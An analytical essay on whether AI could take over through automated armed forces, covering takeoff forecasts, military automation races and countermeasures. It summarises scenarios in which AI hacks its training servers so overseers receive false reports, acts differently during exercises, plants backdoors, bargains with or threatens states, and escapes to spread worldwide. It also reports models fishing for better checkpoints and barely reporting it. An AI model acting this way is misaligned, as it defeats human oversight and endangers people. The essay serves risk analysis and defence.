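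Fable 5 found nothing that helped. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training. Sol had mostly copied the method from older work. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation made their scores look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up barely mentioned them. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had evidently memorised the human paper, scored highest of the models but still fell short of the human method.

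This is only one task, and Owen and Bye expect progress to be quick. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, in which agents could do the engineering but couldn't produce research that people would accept.

The two sets of findings fit together fairly well. AI can make human researchers many times faster at writing code and running experiments while still being poor at deciding what to try. This is roughly the intern of 2022, except that each researcher now has many of them. It is also what Christiano predicted. AI has been a mediocre contributor to its own improvement for at least a year, so Yudkowsky's gap of a month looks wrong, unless he would count it as self-improvement only once humans are no longer involved.

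### How much longer the gradual part might last

Forecasts have changed considerably this year. In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to 75%. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028.

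After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI-driven acceleration is now five months ahead of the scenario. All of them expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

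A rough model shows how sensitive such forecasts are. Call the progress Anthropic used to make in a year an "old year", and suppose that each old year of progress raises the pace of research by a factor *f*. From a starting pace *P*, the pace becomes infinite on paper after

1 / (*P* × ln *f*) years

METR's figures give a starting pace of 1.9 times the old one. If AI went from contributing almost nothing to speeding up progress 1.7 times while Anthropic made as much progress as 1.9 years at the old pace would have brought, then each year's worth of that progress raised the pace by about 32%.

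| Rise in pace per old year of progress | Time until the runaway |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 years |
| 32% | 1.9 years |
| 70% | 1 year |
| 100% | 9 months |

Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, so it corresponds roughly to the 70% row. Nobody knows which row is right, and *f* could well fall as the easy ideas run out. Even with unlimited researchers, computing power for experiments would still be limited.

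The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He has argued before that research labour can't replace the computing power that experiments need. That view would put him near the top of the table or off it.

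If Lifland and colleagues are right, Christiano's prediction of years of warning could come true even though his own test fails. The test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Output still grows at around 3% a year, and doubling in four years would take 19% a year. If AI becomes superintelligent in 2028 and output then doubles within a year, there will have been no time for the four-year doubling to come first. Regulation and slow adoption would have kept AI from noticeably raising growth before then, as Yudkowsky warned.

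For armed forces, what matters is how many years they have with AI that is worth giving work to. The answer depends on when the clock starts as well as when it stops:

| AI surpasses human experts by the end of | Years since ChatGPT | Years since AI began measurably speeding up research (late 2025) | Years left from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2028 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2040 | 18 | 15 | 14 |

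The first column is too generous, since a 2022 chatbot could draft a memo but could not be trusted to plan an air campaign. Two to six years is a fair range if the short forecasts hold. That is close to the roughly four years in Astral Codex Ten's account of Tom Davidson's model, and much longer than Yudkowsky's week.

But most of those years may already be over. One or two more would give armies enough time to mobilise, or to connect AI to the command systems and drones they already own, which is largely a matter of software. Designing and fielding a new weapon would take longer, even at the speed of the Manhattan Project, though Erdil's fourteen years would be enough to develop another fighter like the F-35.

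## How do armed forces become a route to takeover when change is gradual?

An army that has useful AI for several years will probably give it work to do. Several writers argue that this could end in an AI takeover without any sudden jump in ability. Their combined argument is that rivalry pushes states to automate their forces, and fighting then becomes too fast and complicated for people to direct, so the forces come to depend on AI that nobody can check. Eventually the AI systems, which already run the army and so don't have to defeat it, either fail together because they share a flaw or stop obeying together.

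### Why rivals would automate

According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), commanders who compare human operators with faster, cheaper machines will conclude that the machines should replace the humans, since turning down a better weapon can look irresponsible. Each country's choice then puts pressure on the others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this to the nuclear arms race and says China and Russia aim to automate much of their forces between 2028 and 2030.

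Carl Shulman makes a stronger version of the argument, based on economic growth. He told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023) that AI and robots could expand industry so quickly that a major power that missed the expansion would be helpless against one that had gone through it. He said the pressure to build robot armies would be worst when rivals are close. A country that is a year or two ahead can put off building armies that might overthrow it, but it may take the risk once its rivals catch up.

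A gradual takeoff is more dangerous in this respect than one in which a single project is far ahead, because nearly equal states, which Gubrud worried about in 1997, have the least time to be careful.

The United States and the Soviet Union held back from using nuclear weapons in some wars where they might have gained from it, which offers some reassurance. But the world kept burning fossil fuels long after scientists had explained the danger. The researchers Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin, who compared seven takeover scenarios in 2021, considered both precedents. They thought AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if people had already seen a smaller disaster of the same kind, knew in advance that using the technology would be catastrophic, and expected the harm to follow quickly. Military automation looks more like fossil fuels on all three counts, because it would probably bring years of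 benefits first.

Generals have a reason for caution that oil companies lacked, because a weapon that might disobey endangers its owner. Rivalry therefore favours AI that seems reliable but may not be.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* proposes that each country insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their forces. Countries have reason to do this because a rival's runaway army would threaten everyone. But compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but a drone flown remotely by a human looks the same as one that flies itself, and a software update can turn the first into the second overnight.

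### When fighting gets too fast for people

Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, argued that AI would do most of the fighting in a future war because decisions have to be quick and each side deliberately makes the conflict complicated to confuse the other.

The need for speed gives armed forces only a limited reason to hand decisions to AI. Since 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx gun, which can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without human input because a person would be too slow. That did not lead the US Navy to automate the decision to go to war. Most important military decisions take days or months, as they did during the slow build-up before the 1991 Gulf War.

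Complexity is a better reason than speed to expect leaders to depend on AI in war. A president might have a month to decide whether to accept a ceasefire. But if billions of drones were fighting and both sides were jamming communications, the only usable account of who was winning would come from AI. The president would still make the decision, but would base it on a summary and a list of options that no person could check.

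Automation would also remove some of the restraints on war. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that human soldiers can refuse an unethical order, feel sorry for civilians or get tired. It also describes experiments by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models tended to escalate simulated conflicts, sometimes to nuclear weapons and often without a clear strategic reason. Those models are now old, and war games are very different from real wars, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

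In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Engineers could build an AI with the same caution, but they would have to think of it beforehand, and their government would have to accept a system that sometimes ignores its own warnings.

### Forces that nobody can check

In a 2021 story, Christiano described what dependence on AI might look like. AI runs factories, shipping and construction. Defence contractors use it to design drones, and the Pentagon uses it to decide what to buy. People can no longer evaluate the designs directly, so they judge them by their results.

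This goes wrong at first, and people notice. In one war game the drones let the enemy take a city, because they had learned that this had no consequences for them as long as the reports from the city looked fine. The military responds by adding satellites and other independent sensors, and by penalising the AI for deceptions discovered later. This works, as do most of the fixes in the story.

But the world keeps getting more complicated. Automated procurement systems buy weapons from fully automated contractors, until even the people in charge of the army cannot understand it. Governments could still shut everything down and find out what is going on, but a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI can produce good forecasts showing this. Eventually nobody can tell whether a factory is making household goods or weapons without asking another AI, and that AI's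 real aim is that nobody ever reports a problem. In the final stage, machines corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Christiano did not offer this as the most likely future. He expected that getting AI to do what people intend would be somewhat easier than the story assumes, and that society would handle AI less well. The story covers roughly three years, and he thought it would be much less frightening over a longer period because people would have time to solve the problems.

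People routinely depend on things they don't understand. In the 2023 talk, Christiano said that he couldn't explain how an Amazon warehouse worked and trusted that somebody could. In his scenario nobody can, so AI systems have to monitor other AI systems. He didn't think this was bad in itself. Even in his hopeful futures, all the AI systems acting together could eventually take over, and they don't because they don't want to.

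People may not be able to find out the systems' goals before reaching that point, because armies have few chances to learn by trial and error. A shop whose pricing AI fails will see it in the accounts within days, but an army can go decades without fighting a major war. It can run exercises in the meantime, but a capable AI might recognise an exercise and behave differently than it would in a war.

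Shulman gave the best reason for optimism. As long as people control its training, a misaligned AI has to keep producing whatever its overseers would rate most highly, including good plans for suppressing a robot rebellion. Overseers can also create fake opportunities for a takeover and see what the AI does. Shulman told Patel that no human conspiracy has ever had to work under such conditions. Partly for this reason, he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at only one in four or one in five.

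Christiano worried about what an AI would learn from being caught misbehaving. It might learn not to misbehave, or to misbehave only when nobody will find out. Either would stop the bad behaviour that people can see, and he didn't know which one training would produce.

Clarke and Martin concluded from stories like these that fixes that work for a while may be worse than fixes that never work. If every attempt to correct the AI failed, a string of early accidents would scare armies away from using it, but fixes that worked for five years would persuade them to hand over more control.

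### A shared flaw or a joint decision

Christiano's earlier essay, *What failure looks like* (2019), describes how people might eventually lose control. In its first half, this happens gradually and without a rebellion, as AI gets better at whatever people can measure and the measures slowly stop matching what people want. For example, an automated police force might reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them.

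The second half of Christiano's scenario is more violent. Training produces some AI systems that seek influence, and they behave well because this gets people to use them. They have reason to keep behaving as long as society could recover from their failure. Christiano expected this to change once many automated systems could fail together and leave people unable to recover, which he called a "correlated automation failure". He thought such a failure would probably come during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong, the disturbance would push others out of the conditions they were built for, and the failures would spread.

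A takeover might also happen without any destruction. Military leaders could give an order and find that nothing carries it out. They would panic and order a response, but that order would fail in the same way.

In a comment on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Richard Ngo questioned why AI systems would ever attempt a takeover. He argued that those with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup on the same day, which we might not recover from but nobody worries about. Another commenter replied that in China's warlord era, many military commanders turned on the central government without much coordination, and argued that modern leaders hold back because a coup would gain them little.

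Ngo thought that how easily AI systems could coordinate depended on how powerful each one was. If each has about as much power as a company, it would be hard for enough of them to coordinate against the rest, but if each has as much as a country, it would be fairly easy. This makes automating armies riskier, because an AI that runs most of a great power's forces has close to the power of a country.

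The systems might not need to coordinate if they fail for the same reason. Engineers often protect against failure by adding layers of safeguards, and Dung and Mai (2025) point out that this works only to the extent that the layers fail independently. Suppose that an army uses four AI systems from different developers, and each has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it disobey in a major war. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all four have one is

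0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the developers' shared training method creates the flaw in every system. The chance that all four disobey is then about 5%, 500 times higher, and buying a fifth system barely changes it. An army with only one supplier would face a 10% chance.

The argument is strong, but a shared flaw isn't enough for a takeover. If every drone stops working, the country is defenceless for a while, but people can scrap the drones and rebuild. For a takeover, the AI systems must also have a goal and be able to use the confusion to achieve it.

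Christiano and Shulman argued in the comments on the essay about how much robot armies mattered. Shulman complained that the essay had left readers thinking no robot army would seize anything, and cited a Vox article as evidence. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of the influence he had in mind. But he expected the failure to come soon after it became possible. He thought this would happen before robots could beat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to win than a clean war. He also thought too much talk of robot armies would make human unity look like a solution. Shulman thought people needed to understand that AI would end up controlling the means of force, however it got there.

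Shulman also imagined an outcome in which AI systems take over the United States and China, along with their robot armies, while Japan's robots still obey people. A takeover through armed forces could therefore stop at national borders, at least for some time.

### How many AIs would it take?

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to show that AI could defeat humanity even if no AI was smarter than a clever person. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) sets out his calculation. He assumed that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy then needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing power that trained the AI could therefore run it for

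10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky noted that this is more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money and buy more hardware.

People could still switch off the servers, so Karnofsky thought the AI copies would need an "AI headquarters", a place where they could safely run computers and factories. To get one, they might use payment or threats to have people rent property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing normal work. If AI already operated large numbers of drones and other military equipment, he thought it could be fairly simple to defend some territory or make a deal with a government. The copies could also help people build robots with hidden ways for AI to take control.

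Karnofsky answered the objection that many competing AIs would balance one another by arguing that, if the AIs are willing to work together, what matters is their total strength against that of humans. He assumed they would be willing and left the reasons for later posts. His calculation therefore supports the claim that AI could win, but is not evidence about whether it would try.

A detailed critique published later that year accepted that Karnofsky's takeover scenario was plausible but objected that it left out geopolitics. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. The critic concluded that a government would probably pay for the first human-level AI and direct it to work on weapons, surveillance and the control of territory before general science. Governments would also build secret, hardened sites to protect the project,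 with their own power supplies and a staff loyal to the nation. An AI that wanted a headquarters could use the site where it was already housed.

The critic doubted that anyone could put hundreds of millions of new workers to use in a year, since somebody has to organise them, and thought the argument didn't need that number anyway. The cost estimate is less convincing, because the critic also noted that the price of computing was halving every two and a half to four years. At that rate, the cost would fall to between $150 billion and $750 billion by 2036, the date Karnofsky used, and a few companies might be able to pay that without a state's help. The point about hardened sites still holds, because a government could nationalise a company's project, as Bostrom expected.

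### Hacking first, force later

Shulman's 2023 interview contains the most detailed account of how AI might get from computers to weapons. He argues that by the time an AI uses robots to shoot people, it must already have done many things its training would have punished, so people must have lost control earlier. Everything they use to control AI is software, including the training process and the tools for inspecting what a model is thinking. An AI that hacks the servers it runs on can change all of these while its overseers keep receiving favorable reports.

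After that, the AI could wait. People would believe the technology was safe and go on building robots, factories and automated forces to keep up with their rivals. By the time of the takeover, the largely automated military might be only months old. Shulman described the takeover much as Christiano had, with the military disobeying an order.

Patel objected that nobody would give one AI control of every robot. Shulman replied that the safeguards between the robots would also be software that AI had helped write. Patel then recalled that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how a programmer could plant a secret login that users would not find by reading the source code.

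Waiting is risky for the AI because people might discover its plot or a newer model might replace it before it acts. An AI that moved early would have no robot army, so Shulman thought it would look for methods that need a lot of knowledge and little equipment. It could steal money and hire people. It could also threaten to release an engineered disease, which might make governments afraid to bomb its data centres.

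The AI could then bargain with states. A country behind in AI might provide land, workers and server farms in return for help catching up. Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to agree. Shulman thought some might, because each would know that another country could accept if it refused, and because the AI could offer individual leaders gifts and also threaten them.

Shulman's precedent was the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The Spanish had better weapons but too few soldiers to beat the Aztec empire alone. The empire's enemies provided most of the soldiers, and the Spanish later subjugated them too. In the AI version, existing armed forces do most of the fighting, while AI improves their aim and helps them find hidden submarines and mobile missiles. Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had beaten a far better-armed opponent. Shulman answered that the Americans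 could destroy any fixed position but lost because they wouldn't, or couldn't, control the population person by person. An AI able to watch everyone through their phones could exercise that control.

The whole account depends on the hacking. If people keep reliable control of even some important servers, the reports stop being uniformly positive and the AI has to act while it's still exposed. The bargaining part is more robust than it looks, because it needs only one state to make a bad decision. But unless its armed forces are fully automated, a state that makes such a deal still has soldiers who could seize the server farm on its territory if they noticed in time that the deal had gone wrong.

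### People who use automated forces

The same armies could let a few people take power from everyone else. Forethought considers a leader whose AI forces are loyal only to him, AI with a secret loyalty that somebody planted during development, and a small group with sole access to the strongest systems.

After a coup of this kind, the dictator can still change course, and may die or lose power, whereas after an AI takeover no human's orders are obeyed.

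A human coup that relies on AI can lead to an AI takeover, though. A commenter on the Forethought post argued that plotters would have to trust their AI with the seizure itself and could not also use people to keep it in check, so a misaligned AI could easily keep the power for itself. The commenter added that a successful coup would be reassuring in one way, since the AI would have conquered a country and then handed it over as instructed.

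An army of machines that always obeys its commander can't rebel, but it makes a coup easy. Machines that refuse some orders could stop a coup, but they could also resist a government's legitimate attempt to shut them down. Shulman has argued that AI forces should reject illegal orders, as human soldiers are supposed to, and that setting the rules for this should require broad support across political parties. That sounds sensible, but somebody must be able to tell a principled refusal from the start of a rebellion, possibly within minutes.

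People could also lose power without any AI seeking it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and spend, and partly because these systems depend on human labour. AI would remove that dependence, and governments funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to their citizens.

Soldiers are a clear example of this dependence. In March 1917, troops in Petrograd who had been firing on demonstrators refused to continue and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. Rulers since then have known that their own armies could do the same. A ruler with an automated army doesn't have to persuade it to obey, and this is true even of an elected ruler in a country that has never had a coup.

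Kulveit and colleagues admit that they know of no concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. They may underrate what citizens could do with their own AI. Shulman suggested to Patel that people with trustworthy AI advisers could keep the final say over matters they don't fully understand, as presidents do with science policy. Such advisers would help voters argue and organise, but the threat that soldiers will refuse to fire would disappear unless someone deliberately built that refusal into the machines that replace them.

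It is doubtful that this kind of drift counts as an AI takeover, since the AI systems may have no goals of their own and may have been obeying orders throughout. But humans could still permanently lose control of their future. The drift would also make a later takeover easier, because the state would already have stopped depending on its people.

### What the gradual stories assume

A fast takeoff requires an extraordinary AI that starts from almost nothing. Gradual stories can work with much weaker AI, but they have to explain why people keep using it for years while things go wrong. Clarke and Martin thought this was the main difference between them. Their comparison looks roughly like this for the stories that matter most to armed forces:

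| Story | Why people keep using the AI | What the AI must be able to do | Do fixes work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI in one laboratory | They have no time to reconsider | Take over from almost nothing | No time to try |
| Christiano 2019, slow loss of control | It is profitable and accidents are rare | Nothing special, because people hand over power | For a while |
| Christiano 2021, sensors that lie | It is profitable and people patch each failure | Deceive the sensors and use robots already in place | For a while |
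| Christiano 2019, sudden breakdown | Competition is strong, despite serious damage | Act during a crisis | Rarely |
| War between automated armies | Each state fears its rivals | Use the weapons it already has | Not for the flaw that matters |

The last story is their own addition. Each AI faithfully serves the country that built it, but the AIs misjudge one another and their own chances of winning, and they have committed in advance to fighting. When war comes, their governments can't get them to stand down. The flaw is hard to find in testing because it appears only when the armies meet. The war could destroy civilisation and leave no AI in control, which would be a catastrophe but not a takeover.

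The gradual scenarios require several things to go wrong in sequence, which limits how likely any one scenario can be. If each of the four steps had a 70% chance, given the steps before it, the chance of all four happening would be 24%. If one step had only a 20% chance, that would fall to about 7%. These numbers are invented for illustration. The least likely step is probably the last, in which many AI systems turn against humans at the same time, because military history has no precedent for it, though it has plenty for rivalry and dependence.

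### How far armed forces had gone by December 2026

The United States used AI heavily in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes how Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds on average, but people could still have had time to check each target, because many teams can work at once. Fifty teams working around the clock would have had over an hour for each target.

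One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, American officials cited in press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). If the officials are right, people had the authority to stop the strike and information that should have led them to do so. Although the AI did not pursue a goal of its own, this would be an early stage of dependence on AI, in which human decisions become a formality.

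Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike. So a private company's general-purpose model was apparently part of a wartime targeting system. Nothing suggests that Claude disobeyed anyone, but an army that builds many systems on one model has the single-supplier problem described above.

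The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports a target start date of 1 October 2027. The plan is good evidence that states are serious about automating their armed forces, but people still command the drones, and a new headquarters doesn't mean that drones choose which wars to fight.

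The rest of the argument depends on these dates. If Lifland and colleagues are right that an AI better than the best human researchers will arrive in 2027, that would be about the same time as the new command and before the 2028–2030 targets for China and Russia. Armies would still consist mostly of people, and an AI trying to take over soon would have to deal with those people by hacking, bargaining or persuasion, as in the early version of Shulman's scenario. If Erdil's median of 2040 is closer, states will have had more than a decade to replace those people.

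## Could armed forces stop an AI takeover if there were time to use them?

As long as people still fly the aircraft and guard the bases, a government with some warning could send its forces against an AI. Given weeks, it could seize or bomb a data centre, or cut its power. Given months, it could also prepare cyberattacks and agree with other governments to shut down parts of the internet. Given years, it could build backup systems for water, electricity and communications, and negotiate inspections with its rivals.

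For armed forces to stop an AI takeover, somebody has to recognise the AI as a threat, and the people in charge have to agree on a response. The forces need a target whose loss would stop the AI, with no working copy left elsewhere. They also have to be able to attack without the AI's help, and the country has to survive the damage. More time makes some of these conditions easier to meet and others harder.

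### Switching off one data centre

An AI would be easiest to stop while it still ran in one place. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), the data centres that develop the strongest models are so large and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. A government wouldn't need its army to shut down a data centre in its own country, because the police and an electricity company could do it.

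A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Bombing the data center would destroy its chips but not a copy moved elsewhere the day before. That copy would still need powerful chips to run, so the attack might slow the AI down a great deal. It would end the danger only if neither the AI nor anyone else had made a copy.

### An AI that has spread around the world

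In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered a much harder case, in which the AI has spread across the world's computers, can survive without human maintenance and is about to cause a catastrophe. He examined three technical measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He left out strikes on power stations and data centres because they would be hard to carry out worldwide, though he thought cutting the power would be better wherever there was a specific target.

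The most drastic measure is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At its strongest the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, which would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin many small components. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth, which leaves 50 volts, and data centres may offer especially good shielding. Each warhead would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take

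0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 warheads

The United States has well over a thousand nuclear warheads deployed, so the number isn't the main obstacle to attacking an AI with an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse would wreck electricity grids, which people might need more than an AI with shielded robots and backups would. The launch would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

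Vermeer's second measure is to shut down the internet, which the United States could attempt in three ways:

| Method | What it would have to control | How the AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that tell networks where to send data | Nearly all the big "backbone" providers at once, most of them probably abroad | Set up its own routes through smaller networks |
| Shut down the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States | Use the numerical addresses directly |
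| Disconnect the physical links | More than 1,000 exchange points and several hundred submarine cables | Use satellites, private cables and links within countries |

The second method looks the most feasible, since the other three operators are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies expired. But website names exist for people's convenience, so losing them might hurt people more than the AI. The third method could disrupt most traffic by taking out the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main groups of cables. The AI would still be on the machines it had already reached, and people would have to hunt it down without the internet.

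The remaining option is to attack the AI with software. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the AI needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue AI relied on stolen machines. However, a hunter under tight human control might lose, and one independent enough to win might become a threat itself.

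Vermeer thought software was more likely to work than the other two options, though very speculative, and concluded that no existing tool was reliable. He suggested using several in layers, with the nuclear pulse as the last resort. The order matters because hunting software needs a network to reach infected machines, and a pulse could destroy the computers the software runs on.

### Threatening the projects instead

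Since an AI that has spread is so hard to remove, a state might prefer to stop a dangerous project before its AI spreads. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence based on this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, because the rival might dominate everyone else or lose control of it. Any state racing for superintelligence would therefore have to assume that others would sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and eventually threats against other targets.

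MAIM has a large advantage as a defence against AI takeover because it doesn't require anyone to prove that an AI is misaligned. A rival would attack the project out of fear for its own position, while the AI was still in a building and under human control.

The rival has to know when to attack, though. Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at thousands of AIs doing AI research without people, which he calls an "intelligence recursion". Wildeford and Delaney replied in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and a state can always take one more small step. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that a recursion comes so late that it leaves little time to respond.

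METR could not narrow down how much progress at Anthropic had sped up, even while working inside the company, and a foreign intelligence agency would probably know less. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that states could use the threat of sabotage to gain the right to inspect one another's projects. MIRI points out that this is circular, because the threat isn't credible until a state can see when its rival has crossed the line.

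Hendrycks and Khoja answered that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also said that red lines needn't be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has taken the grid down. But the power grid is a weak comparison, because everyone can tell when a blackout has happened. If AI does 80% of a company's research in one month and 90% the next, there may be no moment at which a government can announce that its rival has gone too far.

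The other dispute is whether sabotage would work. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, affected only about 11% of those it could have, according to MIRI. A twelve-month AI project that lost 11% of its chips and slowed in proportion would take thirteen and a half months. Saboteurs would have to destroy three-quarters of the chips to stretch it to four years. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects but never stopped them.

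Hendrycks and Khoja think states could do better than that, since they could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But a bigger attack is riskier. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that possible domination by an American AI was better than nuclear war, and then the threat would fail. MIRI would prefer to set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or at large concentrations of them, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That seems right, although states would have to give up a lot of ordinary AI to do it.

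### Can a lead become decisive over several years?

A long takeoff could still leave defenders too far behind to win. Sotala argued this in 2016, and Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, supported it with history in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He was answering gradualists who said that rivals would have AI only slightly weaker than the leader's and would unite against the leader.

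Kokotajlo thought that, since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead had probably been enough to conquer everyone else. If a gradual takeoff is like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, the lead needed should shrink to between three years and about four months. Companies often have leads that long, and one might keep its lead for the few years the takeoff lasts. He thought that no country conquered the world during the Industrial Revolution because spies and imitators had decades to copy each country's inventions, but that a company might keep its ideas secret for a year or two.

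In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, written in early 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. He had let the necessary lead shrink as progress sped up, but had forgotten that the actual lead shrinks too. Suppose that the leader has 90 secret ideas and the runner-up normally finds 30 ideas a year:

| Pace of progress | Runner-up finds | Time to catch up on 90 ideas | Lead needed to dominate | The same lead in ideas |
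|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 30 ideas a year | 3 years | 30 years | 900 |
| 10 times faster | 300 ideas a year | 3.6 months | 3 years | 900 |
| 100 times faster | 3,000 ideas a year | 11 days | 3.6 months | 900 |

The number of ideas is invented, but at every takeoff speed the leader has only a tenth of the secrets it needs to dominate. Kokotajlo compared building up that many to turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

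An AI project might still gain a large enough lead if it made most of its own progress. Kokotajlo compared two such projects to cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of their acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, which stands for public research, the gap in seconds becomes much smaller. He guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead.

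The correction should reassure armed forces only as long as research is shared, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that sharing may be declining. The 30-year figure is also uncertain. Germany's army of 1939 would have had tanks and bombers against the cavalry of 1910, but it would have struggled to buy enough fuel for them.

Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that the company wouldn't need to fight, because AI systems that already controlled it could win over the American government through lobbying, activism and some trickery. An army can't do much about that, because its job is to obey the government.

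### Losing control before anyone notices

By 2021 Kokotajlo cared less about who could dominate the world than about the "point of no return", after which people can no longer prevent a takeover. That point could come well before any visible seizure of power. A government with a full-strength army and a year of peace left might already be unable to prevent a takeover.

Kokotajlo also cited the Spanish conquistadors as a precedent for small groups using modest technological advantages to defeat much larger ones. Shulman stressed the conquistadors' local allies, but Francisco Pizarro's capture of the Inca ruler Atahualpa in November 1532 is closer to Kokotajlo's point. Pizarro had fewer than 200 men. The Inca state kept working and followed Atahualpa's orders for about eight months while he was a captive, and his armies, many times larger than Pizarro's force, did not rescue him.

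The precedent has limits. The Inca had just fought a civil war, and disease had probably killed many of them. Other expeditions with similar weapons failed completely. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and four survived. So a modest advantage sometimes allows a conquest, but the famous cases are weak evidence of how often it does.

### Recognising the attack and agreeing to act

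A government might also fail to act while it still could. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise, run four times at RAND, in which analysts and current and former officials played the American president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, power and water has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The scenario then moves forward a week, and the players learn that AI agents are responsible and are spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

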